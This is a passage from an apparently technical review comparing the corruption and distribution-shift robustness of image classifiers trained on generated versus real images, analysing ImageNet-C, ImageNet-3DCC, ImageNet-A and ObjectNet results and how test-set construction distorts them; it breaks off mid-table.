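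Singh and colleagues used five corruptions from ImageNet-C: shot noise (the speckle in photographs taken in poor light), motion blur, snow, pixelation and JPEG compression. They took five more from ImageNet-3DCC, the depth-aware set that Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*. These are two kinds of focus blur, fog, and two kinds of motion blur, one from a camera moving sideways and one from a camera moving forwards. ImageNet-C has 19 corruptions and ImageNet-3DCC has 12, and Singh and colleagues say they tested only some of them because their time and resources were limited.

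They don't state the severity levels. Their real-data ResNet-50 averages 48% accuracy on the ImageNet-C corruptions, far above Bansal and Grover's 20.5% at the most severe level, so they probably included milder ones.

| Model | Training images | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Relative corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2M real | 80.1 | 53.0 | 66.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2M generated | 42.9 | 14.4 | 33.5 |
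| ViT-B | 1.2M real | 76.8 | 53.6 | 69.7 |
| ViT-B | 16M generated | 51.0 | 25.4 | 49.8 |
| CLIP | 400M real | 68.3 | 45.6 | 66.8 |
| CLIP | 371M generated | 55.1 | 23.5 | 42.6 |
| DINOv2 | 142M real | 84.5 | 70.9 | 83.9 |
| MoCo v3 | 1.2M real | 76.7 | 54.3 | 70.8 |
| MAE | 1.2M real | 67.6 | 34.5 | 51.0 |
| SynCLR | 600M generated | 80.5 | 49.9 | 62.0 |

In the three direct pairs, the model trained on generated images scores 33, 20 and 24 points lower in relative corruption accuracy. Singh and colleagues' conclusion that such models are significantly less robust in every category is too broad for the encoders trained without labels, since SynCLR beats MAE by 11 points. However, MAE is a weak baseline here. It learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture, and its features tend to do poorly when the encoder is frozen, as it was in this comparison.

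### Differences between corruptions

The next table shows the deficit for each corruption. Each entry is the real-data model's relative accuracy minus that of its synthetic-trained counterpart, in percentage points, calculated from the published scores. For SynCLR, the real-data model here is MoCo v3, which also learns by matching pictures that belong together.

| Corruption | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | CLIP | SynCLR |
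|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 58 | 19 | 29 | 21 |
| Motion blur | 46 | 26 | 26 | 17 |
| Snow | 39 | 24 | 26 | 10 |
| Pixelation | 39 | 22 | 27 | 12 |
| JPEG compression | 42 | 24 | 32 | 18 |
| **Average, ImageNet-C** | 45 | 23 | 28 | 16 |
| Near focus | 17 | 16 | 20 | 1 |
| Far focus | 18 | 17 | 21 | 1 |
| Fog | 19 | 16 | 19 | 1 |
| Sideways motion blur | 22 | 18 | 20 | 3 |
| Forward motion blur | 24 | 20 | 21 | 4 |
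| **Average, ImageNet-3DCC** | 20 | 17 | 20 | 2 |

In every column, the deficit is larger on the ImageNet-C corruptions than on the depth-aware ones. SynCLR nearly matches MoCo v3 on the depth-aware corruptions, although its raw accuracy is slightly higher (59.4% against 58.1%). SynCLR's deficit against DINOv2 is 12 points on the depth-aware corruptions and 32 points on the ImageNet-C corruptions.

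The ranking of ImageNet-C corruptions by deficit differs between models. Shot noise produces the largest deficit for the ResNet-50 and the smallest for the ViT-B. It is the only kind of noise in the test, so these results are weak evidence about noise in general.

The type of corruption can't fully explain the difference between the two sets, because both contain motion blur. The real-data ResNet-50 has similar scores on ImageNet-C's motion blur (47.6%) and ImageNet-3DCC's forward motion blur (50.4%), while its counterpart trained on generated images scores 5.6% on ImageNet-C's and 16.8% on ImageNet-3DCC's. Depth-aware blur varies across the scene, so parts of the image may stay clear enough for the model to use. Differences in how the two test sets were resized or saved could also contribute.

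### Separating the training images from other differences

The paired models differ in more than their training images. The real-data baselines are public models with their own augmentation recipes, and Singh and colleagues did not retrain either member of a pair to match the other. Recipes and architectures strongly affect corruption robustness. The five supervised real-data networks were all trained on the same 1.2 million photographs, but their relative corruption accuracy ranges from 66.1% for the ResNet-50 to 83.8% for the transformer DeiT III. This spread of about 18 points is nearly as large as the deficit in the ViT-B pair.

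Augmentation alone can produce a difference of this size. TrivialAugment applies a randomly chosen transformation to each training image. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025), adding it raised accuracy on CIFAR-100-C, a corruption test with very small images, from 48.8% to 65.9%.

The low clean accuracy of the models trained on generated images is another problem. Relative corruption accuracy can flatter a weak classifier, but it can also do the opposite. Suppose that a corruption divides the odds of a correct answer by a factor k for every classifier. If o is a classifier's odds on clean images, its relative corruption accuracy is:

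R = (1 + o) / (k + o)

Suppose corruption divides a classifier's odds of being correct by k = 3. A classifier with 80% clean accuracy (odds o = 4) falls to 57%, so it retains 71% of its clean accuracy (R = 5/7). One with 50% clean accuracy (o = 1) falls to 25%, so it retains 50% (R = 2/4). The weaker classifier looks 21 points less robust, even though corruption divides both classifiers' odds by the same factor.

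Each real-data model supplies a value of k for its counterpart, which gives the corrupted accuracy to expect from the counterpart's clean accuracy alone.

| Model trained on generated images | ImageNet-C, expected | ImageNet-C, actual | 3DCC, expected | 3DCC, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 14.7 | 6.4 | 20.3 | 22.3 |
| ViT-B | 23.9 | 21.6 | 29.5 | 29.1 |
| CLIP | 28.0 | 17.4 | 36.9 | 29.7 |
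| SynCLR (k from MoCo v3) | 56.1 | 40.4 | 63.5 | 59.4 |

By this estimate, the two supervised models do about as well on the depth-aware corruptions as their clean accuracy predicts, and the ViT-B falls only slightly short on ImageNet-C. The ResNet-50 gets less than half the expected accuracy on ImageNet-C, while CLIP and SynCLR fall short on both sets. The estimate depends on k being the same at every level of clean accuracy, and two models are too few to check that.

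Twelve CLIP models provide a better comparison. Fan and colleagues trained them on real images, generated images or a mixture of the two, at four dataset sizes, and Singh and colleagues tested them all on the ImageNet-C corruptions. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then relative corruption accuracy, both as fractions.

| Training images | 64M | 128M | 256M | 371M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.55 / 0.44 | 0.60 / 0.46 | 0.65 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.52 |
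| Generated | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.51 / 0.28 | 0.54 / 0.31 | 0.55 / 0.31 |
| Mixed | 0.56 / 0.46 | 0.62 / 0.48 | 0.65 / 0.52 | 0.66 / 0.52 |

At 371 million images, the deficit is 21 points. It was 28 points on the same corruptions in the original pair, which used a real-data CLIP from another source. About a quarter of the 28-point deficit therefore reflects the choice of baseline.

The table also compares two CLIP models that both reach 55% accuracy on clean photographs. The one trained on 64 million real images has a relative corruption accuracy of 0.44, compared with 0.31 for the one trained on 371 million generated images. This 13-point gap is less than half the original 28-point deficit, but neither low clean accuracy nor a difference in public baselines can explain it. It is the paper's most convincing evidence that generated images themselves give less protection against corruption, although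 it covers only one kind of model and five corruptions.

The real-data series also supports the assumption about k. As the training set grows from 64 million to 371 million images, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of about 1.6 on both clean and corrupted test images.

Training on more generated images improved corruption robustness only slightly. Relative corruption accuracy rose from 0.29 to 0.31 as the generated set grew almost sixfold, while the real-data models rose from 0.44 to 0.52.

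### Possible causes

Singh and colleagues attribute the deficit to generated images being too clean. In their account, a classifier trained on real photographs learns to cope with noise, blur and compression damage because those photographs already contain them. They did not test this, either by measuring how common such flaws are in the two kinds of training image or by adding flaws to the generated ones.

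Research on detecting generated images offers some indirect support. In an experiment in *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* (2025), most existing detectors failed after only slight JPEG compression, often mistaking compressed generated images for real ones. Compression traces evidently help distinguish real photographs from generated images, at least in the datasets used to train the detectors. The pattern across corruptions also fits this explanation. JPEG compression gives a larger deficit than artificial snow in all four comparisons, though only slightly for the ViT-B. Focus blur, which generators readily imitate because many photographs have a soft background, gives some of the smallest deficits.

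But another explanation predicts much the same pattern. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that generated images differ from real ones most in texture and fine detail, so a classifier trained on them may depend on details that are slightly wrong and that noise or compression easily destroys. In that case, adding noise to the generated images would help only if it stopped the classifier from using those details.

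An experiment could separate the two by training the same network on clean generated images, on generated images with random noise, blur and compression, and on real photographs, using the same augmentation recipe for all three. The test corruptions would need to differ from those added in training, since a classifier trained on JPEG damage will do better on JPEG damage. No published study appears to have done this on ImageNet with text-to-image training data.

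Singh and colleagues used the same five ImageNet-C corruptions to test ViT-B models that Fan and colleagues had trained on images generated from three kinds of prompt.

| Prompts | Clean accuracy, 1M | Relative corruption accuracy, 1M | Clean accuracy, 16M | Relative corruption accuracy, 16M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Captions | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
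| 80 templates | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

With 16 million training images, template prompts raise relative corruption accuracy from 0.42 to 0.54. The ViT-B trained on real data scores 0.65 on the same five corruptions, so templates close about half the gap between synthetic and real training data. Better general recognition can't explain this gain, because caption prompts give the highest clean accuracy but barely improve robustness.

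Eight of the 80 templates that Bansal and Grover list ask for a blurry, pixelated, low-resolution or "jpeg corrupted" photo. If the generator followed the prompts evenly, that would be about 1.6 million pictures in a set of 16 million. Pixelation and JPEG compression are also two of the five corruptions in the test. The gain may therefore come from training on images with similar damage, which would support Singh and colleagues' explanation. It may equally come from the sketches and toys, which make surface detail a less reliable clue. Retraining without the eight templates would help to decide between these explanations, as would scores for each corruption, which the ablation does not include.

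If the second explanation were right, models that rely more on shape would be more robust. Singh and colleagues measured shape bias as how often a model chose shape over texture in about 1,200 pictures where the two conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The ViT-B trained on generated images chose shape 56% of the time, against 34% for its real-data counterpart. The CLIP models scored 58% and 47%, and the two ResNet-50s 19% and 21%. Earlier work had linked shape bias to corruption robustness, but of these six models, the two with the highest shape bias are both less robust than their counterparts. Even among the ViT-Bs trained on generated images, shape bias and robustness are only loosely related. At 16 million images, templates give the highest shape bias (69%) and the highest robustness, but captions give a lower shape bias than class names (45% against 56%) and slightly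 better robustness.

### Adding generated images to real ones

The deficit disappears when the training set also contains real images. In the CLIP series, the mixed models match or slightly exceed the real-data models at every size, even though they were trained on fewer real images because the total number of images is fixed. Their leads of up to 0.02 are too small to interpret without repeated runs, but replacing some real images with generated ones evidently did no harm.

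Bansal and Grover obtained a similar result on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. Their classifiers average 20.5% accuracy when trained on photographs, 3.3% when trained on generated images and 21.75% when trained on both.

The two studies are therefore compatible, although one reports a serious weakness and the other a gain. In both, training on generated images alone sharply lowers corruption robustness, while training on a mix of generated images and photographs preserves it. The photographs supply whatever the generated images lack, whether everyday damage or realistic texture.

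Bansal and Grover's gain of 1.25 points is weak evidence that generated images themselves add robustness. The mixed classifiers probably had twice as many training updates, and the paper gives no error bars for ImageNet-C. The paper's templates also included the eight that describe damaged photos.

Classifiers trained only on generated images have a reported effective robustness of 25.5 points on ImageNet-C, where they classified 3.3% of images correctly. These figures imply a predicted accuracy of −22.2%, an impossible value that comes from extending the straight-line baseline to such weak classifiers.

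### Results from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the audit with newer text-to-image models. Liu and colleagues used EDM2, which takes no text prompts, for their ImageNet-C results. The most detailed newer experiments, by Siedel and colleagues, used a similar generator, EDM, and small images.

Siedel and colleagues kept the number of training images per epoch constant and replaced a share of the real ones with generated ones, so longer training can't explain their gains. They combined this with TrivialAugment and with style transfer, which repaints a picture with the textures of a randomly chosen painting. An encoder converts the picture c and the painting s into features, and the features of the picture are rescaled:

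AdaIN(c, s) = σ(s) · (c − μ(c)) / σ(c) + μ(s)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each feature across the image. The result has the layout of the picture but the feature statistics of the painting, and a decoder converts it back into pixels. Siedel and colleagues expected this method to suit generated images, which tend to have good shapes and flawed textures.

The table gives accuracy on clean and corrupted pictures. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

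| Training method | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 77.4 | 48.8 | 62.0 | 24.6 |
| With generated images | 80.3 | 52.0 | 73.4 | 33.7 |
| With style transfer | 78.9 | 62.3 | 64.2 | 34.8 |
| With TrivialAugment | 81.9 | 65.9 | 68.0 | 39.4 |
| With generated images and TrivialAugment | 82.3 | 67.1 | 73.7 | 45.6 |
| With all three | 82.4 | 71.6 | 73.1 | 48.0 |

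Generated images raise accuracy on corrupted images by 3 points on CIFAR-100-C and 9 on TinyImageNet-C, but TrivialAugment raises it by 17 and 15 without a generator. On CIFAR-100, generated images help about as much on clean images as on corrupted ones. The gain is larger on TinyImageNet because the generator was trained on the full ImageNet, so its images carry information from photographs outside the classifier's training set. Each score is the best of three runs, so differences of about a point are unreliable.

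TrivialAugment's advantage depends partly on the test. Siedel and colleagues used a second set of corruptions, chosen to differ from the usual ones. On the TinyImageNet version, generated images alone gave 39.9%, TrivialAugment alone 37.4%, and plain training 31.0%.

With style transfer, a classifier trained only on generated TinyImageNet images almost matched the clean accuracy of one trained on real images and exceeded its corruption robustness, so synthetic-only training does not have to result in low robustness. However, the real-data classifier was trained without style transfer, which in the table adds 10 points on TinyImageNet-C when the training images are real.

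The most direct remedy is to add noise to the training images. Siedel and colleagues added random noise in patches and erased random parts of the images, on top of all three methods. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points on CIFAR-100-C and fell by 0.8 points on TinyImageNet-C. They left out the noise types used in the tests, but the effect of noise alone is unknown because they applied it together with erasing.

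Artificially degrading training images can also make them less useful for recognising ordinary pictures. In *SynGallery*, Bartkowiak, Markil and colleagues (2026) placed scans of 4,898 paintings in computer-modelled galleries and used the rendered views to train a network to identify a painting from a visitor's photograph. The renders improved recognition, mostly because they showed each painting from five angles. Adding blur, sensor noise and compression to make the renders resemble phone pictures consistently made recognition worse. The renders did not come from a text-to-image model, and the visitors' photographs were not deliberately corrupted, so the same treatment might still help on ImageNet-C.

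Models that score higher on artificial corruptions would probably also handle real ones better. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) found a strong correlation between average performance under artificial corruptions and in real bad weather. The models they tested were trained on real photographs and label every pixel of a street scene instead of naming one object, so the correlation may be weaker for classifiers trained on generated images.

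## What ImageNet-A and ObjectNet measure, and why the gap there is hard to read

ImageNet-A and ObjectNet contain only undamaged photographs, which text-to-image models imitate well, but generated training images help less there than on drawings. Classifiers trained only on generated images score lower on ImageNet-A than those trained on real photographs, and adding generated images to the full ImageNet changes ObjectNet accuracy by about a point. The way researchers built the two test sets also affects the scores, and on ImageNet-A it can even reverse the order of two classifiers. These results therefore don't establish that generated images lack something real photographs have, such as odd viewpoints.

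### How a photograph gets into ImageNet-A

To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019, *Natural Adversarial Examples*) first chose 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to confuse with each other. They wanted every error to be glaring, like mistaking a Persian cat for a candle rather than a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They then downloaded photographs that web users had tagged with these classes.

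Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the photographs for ImageNet-A with two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. They had fine-tuned one on the 200 ImageNet classes that ImageNet-A uses and restricted the other's output to those classes. Each network classified ten crops of every photograph, and the researchers deleted the photograph if either network classified any crop correctly. They also deleted any photograph for which either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.

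Some mistakes, such as confusing Persian cats with lynxes, were far more common than others, so Hendrycks and colleagues kept at most 15 photographs of each mistake to get a wide range of errors. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then picked out clear photographs that each showed only one class.

For dragonflies, the researchers started with 81,413 photographs. Filtering with the two networks left 8,925, and the limit of 15 photographs per wrong label left 1,452. The students chose 80 of these, about one in a thousand of the original photographs. Given the limit, the 1,452 photographs must include at least 97 different wrong labels.

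An ImageNet-A score therefore doesn't measure how often a classifier would be wrong on the photographs it is given in actual use. Because the dataset limits repeated mistakes, a training method that eliminated one kind of confusion would gain at most 15 of the 7,500 photographs, or 0.2 points. A large improvement requires fixing many unrelated mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of the photographs correctly.

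### Why the filter distorts comparisons

Suppose that f is the filtering network and g is another classifier. If the researchers keep exactly those photographs that f gets wrong, the accuracy of g on the filtered set is:

P(g right | f wrong) = (a_g − a_both) / (1 − a_f)

Here a_f and a_g are the accuracies of classifiers f and g on the unfiltered photographs, and a_both is the share of photographs that both get right. The score of g depends on its own accuracy and on how much its correct answers overlap with those of f.

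Suppose the filtering network classifies 800 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and deleting those 800 leaves a test set of 200. A very similar classifier also gets 800 of the 1,000 right, but 780 of those are among the deleted photographs, so it gets only 20 of the remaining 200 right and scores 10%. A weaker but less similar classifier gets 600 of the 1,000 right, and 540 of those are among the deleted photographs, so it gets 60 of the remaining 200 right and scores 30%.

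The same effect appears in real results. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, scored six networks with the usual image processing.

| Network | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2 | 14.2 | 1.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.5 | 27.6 | 1.4 |
| VGG-16 | 71.4 | 28.3 | 2.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8 | 36.2 | 0.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8 | 30.9 | 9.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0 | 66.3 | 71.3 |

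ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/32 are equally accurate on ImageNet. ResNet-50 is 5 points better on ObjectNet, but on ImageNet-A it scores almost 0% and ViT-B/32 almost 10%. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the networks used to filter ImageNet-A, gets nearly twice as many ObjectNet photographs right as AlexNet but does slightly worse on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that ResNet-18 did worse than AlexNet on ImageNet-A, with 1.15% against 1.77%.

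The filter used to build ImageNet-A holds the standard ResNet-50 to 0.0%, so the 3.6% that Sariyildiz and colleagues got from a 1,000-class ResNet-50 trained on generated images doesn't show that their model is better. A fairer comparison is with a ResNet-50 that wasn't used for the filtering. Hendrycks and colleagues trained one from scratch on ImageNet, and it scores 2.17%.

The classifier trained on generated images is still 1.4 points ahead, or about 107 photographs, which is more than the random choice of test images would explain. But the filter probably still lowers the retrained real-data network's score more, because that network shares both its architecture and its training photographs with the filter, while the one trained on generated images shares only the architecture. The ResNet-50 with an improved training recipe gets 11.1% without any generated images. Hendrycks and colleagues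 reached 7.3% just by adding CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one training picture into another.

Top-5 accuracy is less distorted, since the filter keeps images where the correct class comes second, as long as its confidence is no more than 15%. On ImageNet-A, the standard ResNet-50 has a top-5 accuracy of 14.4%, and the one trained on generated images has 15.1%. On ordinary validation photographs their top-5 scores are 92.9% and 70.3%, so the filter evidently still lowers the standard network's score.

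The distortion should generally favour classifiers trained on generated images, because their mistakes are likely to differ more from the filter's. It therefore cannot explain why they score lower on ImageNet-A than classifiers trained on real images with the same recipe, as they do in Fan and colleagues' experiments with a ViT-B. The gap might well be larger without the filter.

Effective robustness is also hard to calculate for ImageNet-A. When Taori and colleagues plotted ImageNet-A accuracy against ordinary accuracy, the trend bent sharply at about the level of ResNet-50. Models below that level scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, and above it scores rose steeply with ordinary accuracy. They therefore fitted a separate line on each side of the bend. Shi and colleagues leave ImageNet-A out of their effective-robustness calculations because of the filtering, but they keep ObjectNet, whose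 makers did not select photographs that a network had misclassified.

The bend matters for weak classifiers. Fan and colleagues' ViT-B trained on 8 million Imagen images scores well below the standard ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs, so the baseline would predict a score near chance. The ViT-B gets 16.4%, nearly all of which would count as effective robustness, even though the same architecture trained on real photographs gets 18.7%.

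Taesiri and colleagues' ImageNet-Hard test set has the same problem with a different filter. It consists of pictures from existing test sets that OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassifies even after many attempts at different zoom levels, so it probably penalises networks that resemble CLIP.

### ObjectNet changes several things at once

ObjectNet's photographs vary in background, rotation and viewpoint by design, but they also differ from ImageNet's in other ways. Paid workers took them at home with a phone app. The scenes contain more objects than ImageNet's close-ups, and the labelled object is often smaller or partly hidden. The choice of classes adds another bias, because the workers could only photograph household objects that they owned and could move.

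Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, tested how much the scene around an object affects accuracy on ObjectNet. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 ObjectNet photographs from the 113 classes shared with ImageNet, and gave standard classifiers only the contents of the box. Accuracy was about 10 to 15 points higher than in the original ObjectNet paper. When he ran both the full photographs and the boxes through his own code, accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes.

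The second figure better estimates the effect of the boxes because it compares results that used the same image processing. The first compares results from different code, and Borji's code gave lower accuracy on full photographs than the original paper reported, possibly because he used no test-time augmentation. The effect also varies by class. Accuracy on bananas, one of the easiest classes when boxes are used, rose from 26.9% to 70.3%.

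Cropping to the box removes other objects, moves the labelled one to the centre and makes it larger, so the gain can't be attributed to removing clutter alone. Cropping also shows the classifier which object to name, which the normal test doesn't do. Given a full photograph of a desk, a classifier may correctly answer "keyboard" and get no credit because the label is "lamp". Borji suggests accepting any object in the scene as correct, but ObjectNet doesn't have the labels needed to do this.

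The boxes seem to help for reasons beyond making the test images resemble ImageNet. Borji fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on ten classes from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with outlined objects, using the same kind of picture for training and testing each time. Its accuracy was 66.9% with full scenes, 78% with boxes and 80.3% with the object cut out on a dark background. With only 300 test images, the difference between boxes and cut-outs could be chance, but the advantage of both over full scenes probably isn't.

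ObjectNet remains hard even with bounding boxes around the objects. The original paper reported a drop of 40 to 45 points from ImageNet to ObjectNet, and Borji estimates that even a 30-point improvement would leave a gap of at least 15. Some of that gap probably comes from viewpoint, rotation, dim light, hands covering the object, and examples that look unlike others of their class.

Labels are another possible cause. While drawing the boxes, Borji came across wrong labels, objects that he could identify only by reading the packaging, and classes that are easy to confuse, such as "envelope" and "letter". He did not count these cases. Still, wrong labels could not hide a large benefit from generated images. If a share e of the labels is wrong and the classifier never matches a wrong label by accident, then:

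measured gain = (1 − e) × true gain

If 10% of the labels were wrong, a true gain of 5 points would still be measured as 4.5, and a measured gain of 1 point would mean a true gain of only 1.1.

A more basic objection, from Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *ImageNet-E*, is that ObjectNet's photographs come from a different source than ImageNet's. A drop in accuracy could therefore come from the new viewpoints and backgrounds or from the new source. Phone cameras, home lighting and the workers' habits all change along with the attributes the test is supposed to control.

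They instead edit ImageNet pictures. They remove an animal from its background, fill the hole, and use a diffusion model to blend the animal back in at another size, position or angle. They can also leave the animal unchanged and make the background busier. Applying 11 edits to 4,352 pictures produced 47,872 test images. Busier backgrounds lowered the accuracy of existing classifiers by an average of 9.23 percentage points.

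This is much better evidence about backgrounds than an ObjectNet score, because the animal and the original source stay the same. But it covers animals and not household objects, and the editing may leave traces that cause errors. A diffusion model also produced part of each edited picture, so the pictures may be more familiar to classifiers trained on generated images than to those trained only on photographs.

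### What happens when a classifier zooms in

Taesiri and colleagues examined framing on both test sets, without using boxes. They resized each picture to 36 scales and, at each scale, took crops centred on nine positions, giving 324 versions. A picture counted as solvable if the classifier got at least one version right. The table shows results for ResNet-50, including those for the 36 most useful versions. The last column gives the paper's estimate for random guessing with 36 attempts.

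| Test set | Standard crop | Any of 36 versions | Any of 324 versions | Guessing, 36 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.8 | 94.5 | 96.8 | 3.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.2 | 55.7 | 66.7 | 18.0 |
| ObjectNet | 36.2 | 69.6 | 76.8 | 31.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 35.4 | 61.4 | 68.8 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.9 | 41.7 | 47.6 | 3.6 |

These are upper limits that a real system couldn't reach, because the classifier can't identify which of its answers is right. There are only 200 possible labels, so a program allowed 324 guesses per picture would always find the correct one by trying each label once. The figures for 36 versions are more informative, but Taesiri and colleagues chose those versions by their success on the same test pictures.

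In a simpler experiment without the repeated attempts, enlarging each ImageNet-A picture and cropping to its centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. (The paper's main table lists the unzoomed figure as 0.21%, a difference too small to matter here.) This change of framing raised accuracy on ImageNet-A more than the improved training recipe did.

Part of this jump may come from how ImageNet-A was filtered. Hendrycks and colleagues removed pictures that a ResNet-50 got right in any of ten standard crops, but they did not check enlarged crops. Enlarging a crop changes the network's answers, so it can get some pictures right that the filter had guaranteed it would get wrong. But zooming to the centre also helped the other networks trained on ImageNet, and it helped on ObjectNet, which has no such filter, so small objects are probably part of the difficulty.

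Taesiri and colleagues also compared the nine positions. With ResNet-50, positions away from the centre lowered the share of solvable pictures by up to 25 points on ImageNet-A and up to 23 points on ObjectNet. The largest differences on the other test sets were about 1 to 5 points. The object in an ImageNet picture probably fills so much of the frame that a crop from almost anywhere shows some of it, while the useful part of an ImageNet-A or ObjectNet picture is smaller and tends to be in the middle.

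On ObjectNet, the shape of the photographs explains some of this. Phone pictures have sides in a ratio of 2:3 or 9:16. The usual processing shrinks the shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps a central square of 224 by 224 pixels. For a 9:16 photograph, that square covers only 43% of the picture, so a classifier's score depends on whether the worker put the object in the middle.

Combining predictions from several enlarged crops of each image raised accuracy on ImageNet, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, but lowered it on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. A classifier could therefore become much better at recognising drawings without getting any better at finding a small object in a photograph.

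### Explanations for the small gains

Generated images often show one large object in the middle. Sariyildiz and colleagues noticed this in Stable Diffusion's output, and they thought real ImageNet photographs had more varied settings and more often showed several objects of the same class. They judged this by eye and did not measure it.

The central position of objects in generated images is unlikely to be the main problem, since the useful part of an ImageNet-A or ObjectNet picture is usually in the centre too. Object size is a more plausible cause. Training with random crops does not help much, because cropping makes an object look larger, not smaller. However, none of these studies varied object size in the generated images, so its effect on the scores is conjecture.

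The most direct evidence is for backgrounds. With 100 classes and a guidance scale of 2, placing objects in varied scenes raised top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-A by 7 points without improving ordinary accuracy. Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 49.1% to 63.1%, close to the 68.7% of the classifier trained on real photographs. The result at the default guidance scale of 7.5 is less clear, because top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by only 2.6 points (from 11.5% to 14.1%) while ordinary accuracy rose by 4.6 points.

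Even the 7-point gain may not be due to backgrounds alone. A prompt that puts a dog in a kitchen probably also makes the dog smaller and adds other objects. To separate these effects, researchers could paste the same generated object into plain and busy scenes at several sizes, train a classifier on each set, and test the classifiers on ImageNet-A.

The case for clutter as an explanation is indirect. Classifiers trained on real photographs do better on Borji's boxes, which crop out the rest of the scene, than on the full photographs. If generated images contain even less clutter than ImageNet's, training on them would do little to teach a classifier to ignore it. Scoring classifiers trained with and without generated images on Borji's boxes would help test this. If the generated images helped on the boxes but not on full photographs, they would have improved recognition of the object itself,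 with the surrounding scene hiding the benefit.

The idea that generated objects appear only from the usual viewpoints has even less support. It fits ObjectNet's design, but an ObjectNet score does not separate the effect of viewpoint from that of framing or camera. Yu and colleagues specified camera angles in their prompts but did not test on ObjectNet, and most of Bansal and Grover's 100-class gain on ObjectNet did not require a generator trained on web images. A direct test would involve prompting for objects lying on their sides or seen from below, checking that the images match the prompts, and adding the same number of conventional pictures in a control run.

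Accuracy on ImageNet-A is also hard to raise with real images. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned their retrained ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A, about 6,000 photographs, and it still got less than 2% of the rest right. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many photographs as the usual ImageNet, raised accuracy from 2.17% to 11.41%. Style transfer, which makes networks rely less on texture, added only 0.13 points. DeepAugment's success suggests that generated drawings might help mainly by weakening the same reliance on texture. If so, a large gain on ImageNet-A would be surprising.

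Another possible explanation is the generator's training data. Feuer and colleagues took a 100-class version of ImageNet and added real web images whose captions mentioned one of the classes. Some came from LAION, which also supplied Stable Diffusion's training images, and others came from YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on each combination.

| Training images | ImageNet-100 | Sketch | R | A |
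|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 80.1 | 29.7 | 23.0 | 9.4 |
| ImageNet-100 and LAION | 81.1 | 47.8 | 41.8 | 12.9 |
| ImageNet-100 and YFCC | 77.3 | 30.9 | 29.3 | 16.6 |

The LAION images raise accuracy by 18 or 19 points on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, but by only 3.5 on ImageNet-A. Generated images produce much the same pattern, although the LAION images are all real. The Flickr photographs lower ordinary accuracy, but they add about 1 point on ImageNet-Sketch, 6 on ImageNet-R and 7 on ImageNet-A. Each ImageNet-A score has a standard error of about 1 point because the test covers only 35 classes, so Flickr's larger gain there is probably not due to chance.

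Larger models show the same contrast. Feuer and colleagues compared two CLIP models, each trained on about 14 million images, one from LAION and the other from YFCC. The LAION model scored higher on ImageNet-R (42.5% versus 22.3%) but lower on ImageNet-A (6.5% versus 13.6%). Their ordinary accuracies were similar, at 35.1% for LAION and 32.4% for YFCC.

YFCC may have an advantage because some of ImageNet-A's images, like YFCC's, came from Flickr. YFCC's snapshots may also be messier than LAION's pictures, which were filtered more strictly. Stable Diffusion's developers narrowed the range further by continuing its training on a subset that an automatic classifier had rated as attractive. The generator could easily have seen many drawings but relatively few photographs of a small object in an untidy room.

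Feuer and colleagues trained no generators, so applying their findings on real LAION images to generated ones is an inference. Researchers could test it by training the same text-to-image model once on LAION and once on Flickr snapshots, then comparing classifiers trained on the output of each. If the classifier trained on the Flickr model's output did clearly better on ImageNet-A, much of the weakness there would come from the web images used to train the generator rather than from the use of generated images.

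## Effective robustness recalculated for synthetic-trained models

A classifier trained only on generated images is less accurate on ordinary photographs, so a low ObjectNet score may reflect that general weakness rather than a particular difficulty with ObjectNet. Effective robustness is the accuracy on a test such as ObjectNet minus the accuracy predicted from performance on ordinary photographs, so it should separate the two. Bansal and Grover report it for both of their training methods. By their figures, synthetic-only training helps most on ObjectNet, with an effective robustness of 49.9 points. That is hard to reconcile with their ResNeXt-50's accuracy on ObjectNet, which is 19.4% after training on generated images and 40.6% after training on photographs.

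### Predictions below zero

Rearranging the definition recovers the accuracy that the baseline must have predicted:

β(acc₁) = acc₂ − ρ

The table applies this to ResNeXt-50. The published values of ρ summarise several networks, so the implied predictions could be a few points off.

| Test set | Accuracy, generated only | ρ | Implied prediction | Accuracy, mixed | ρ | Implied prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
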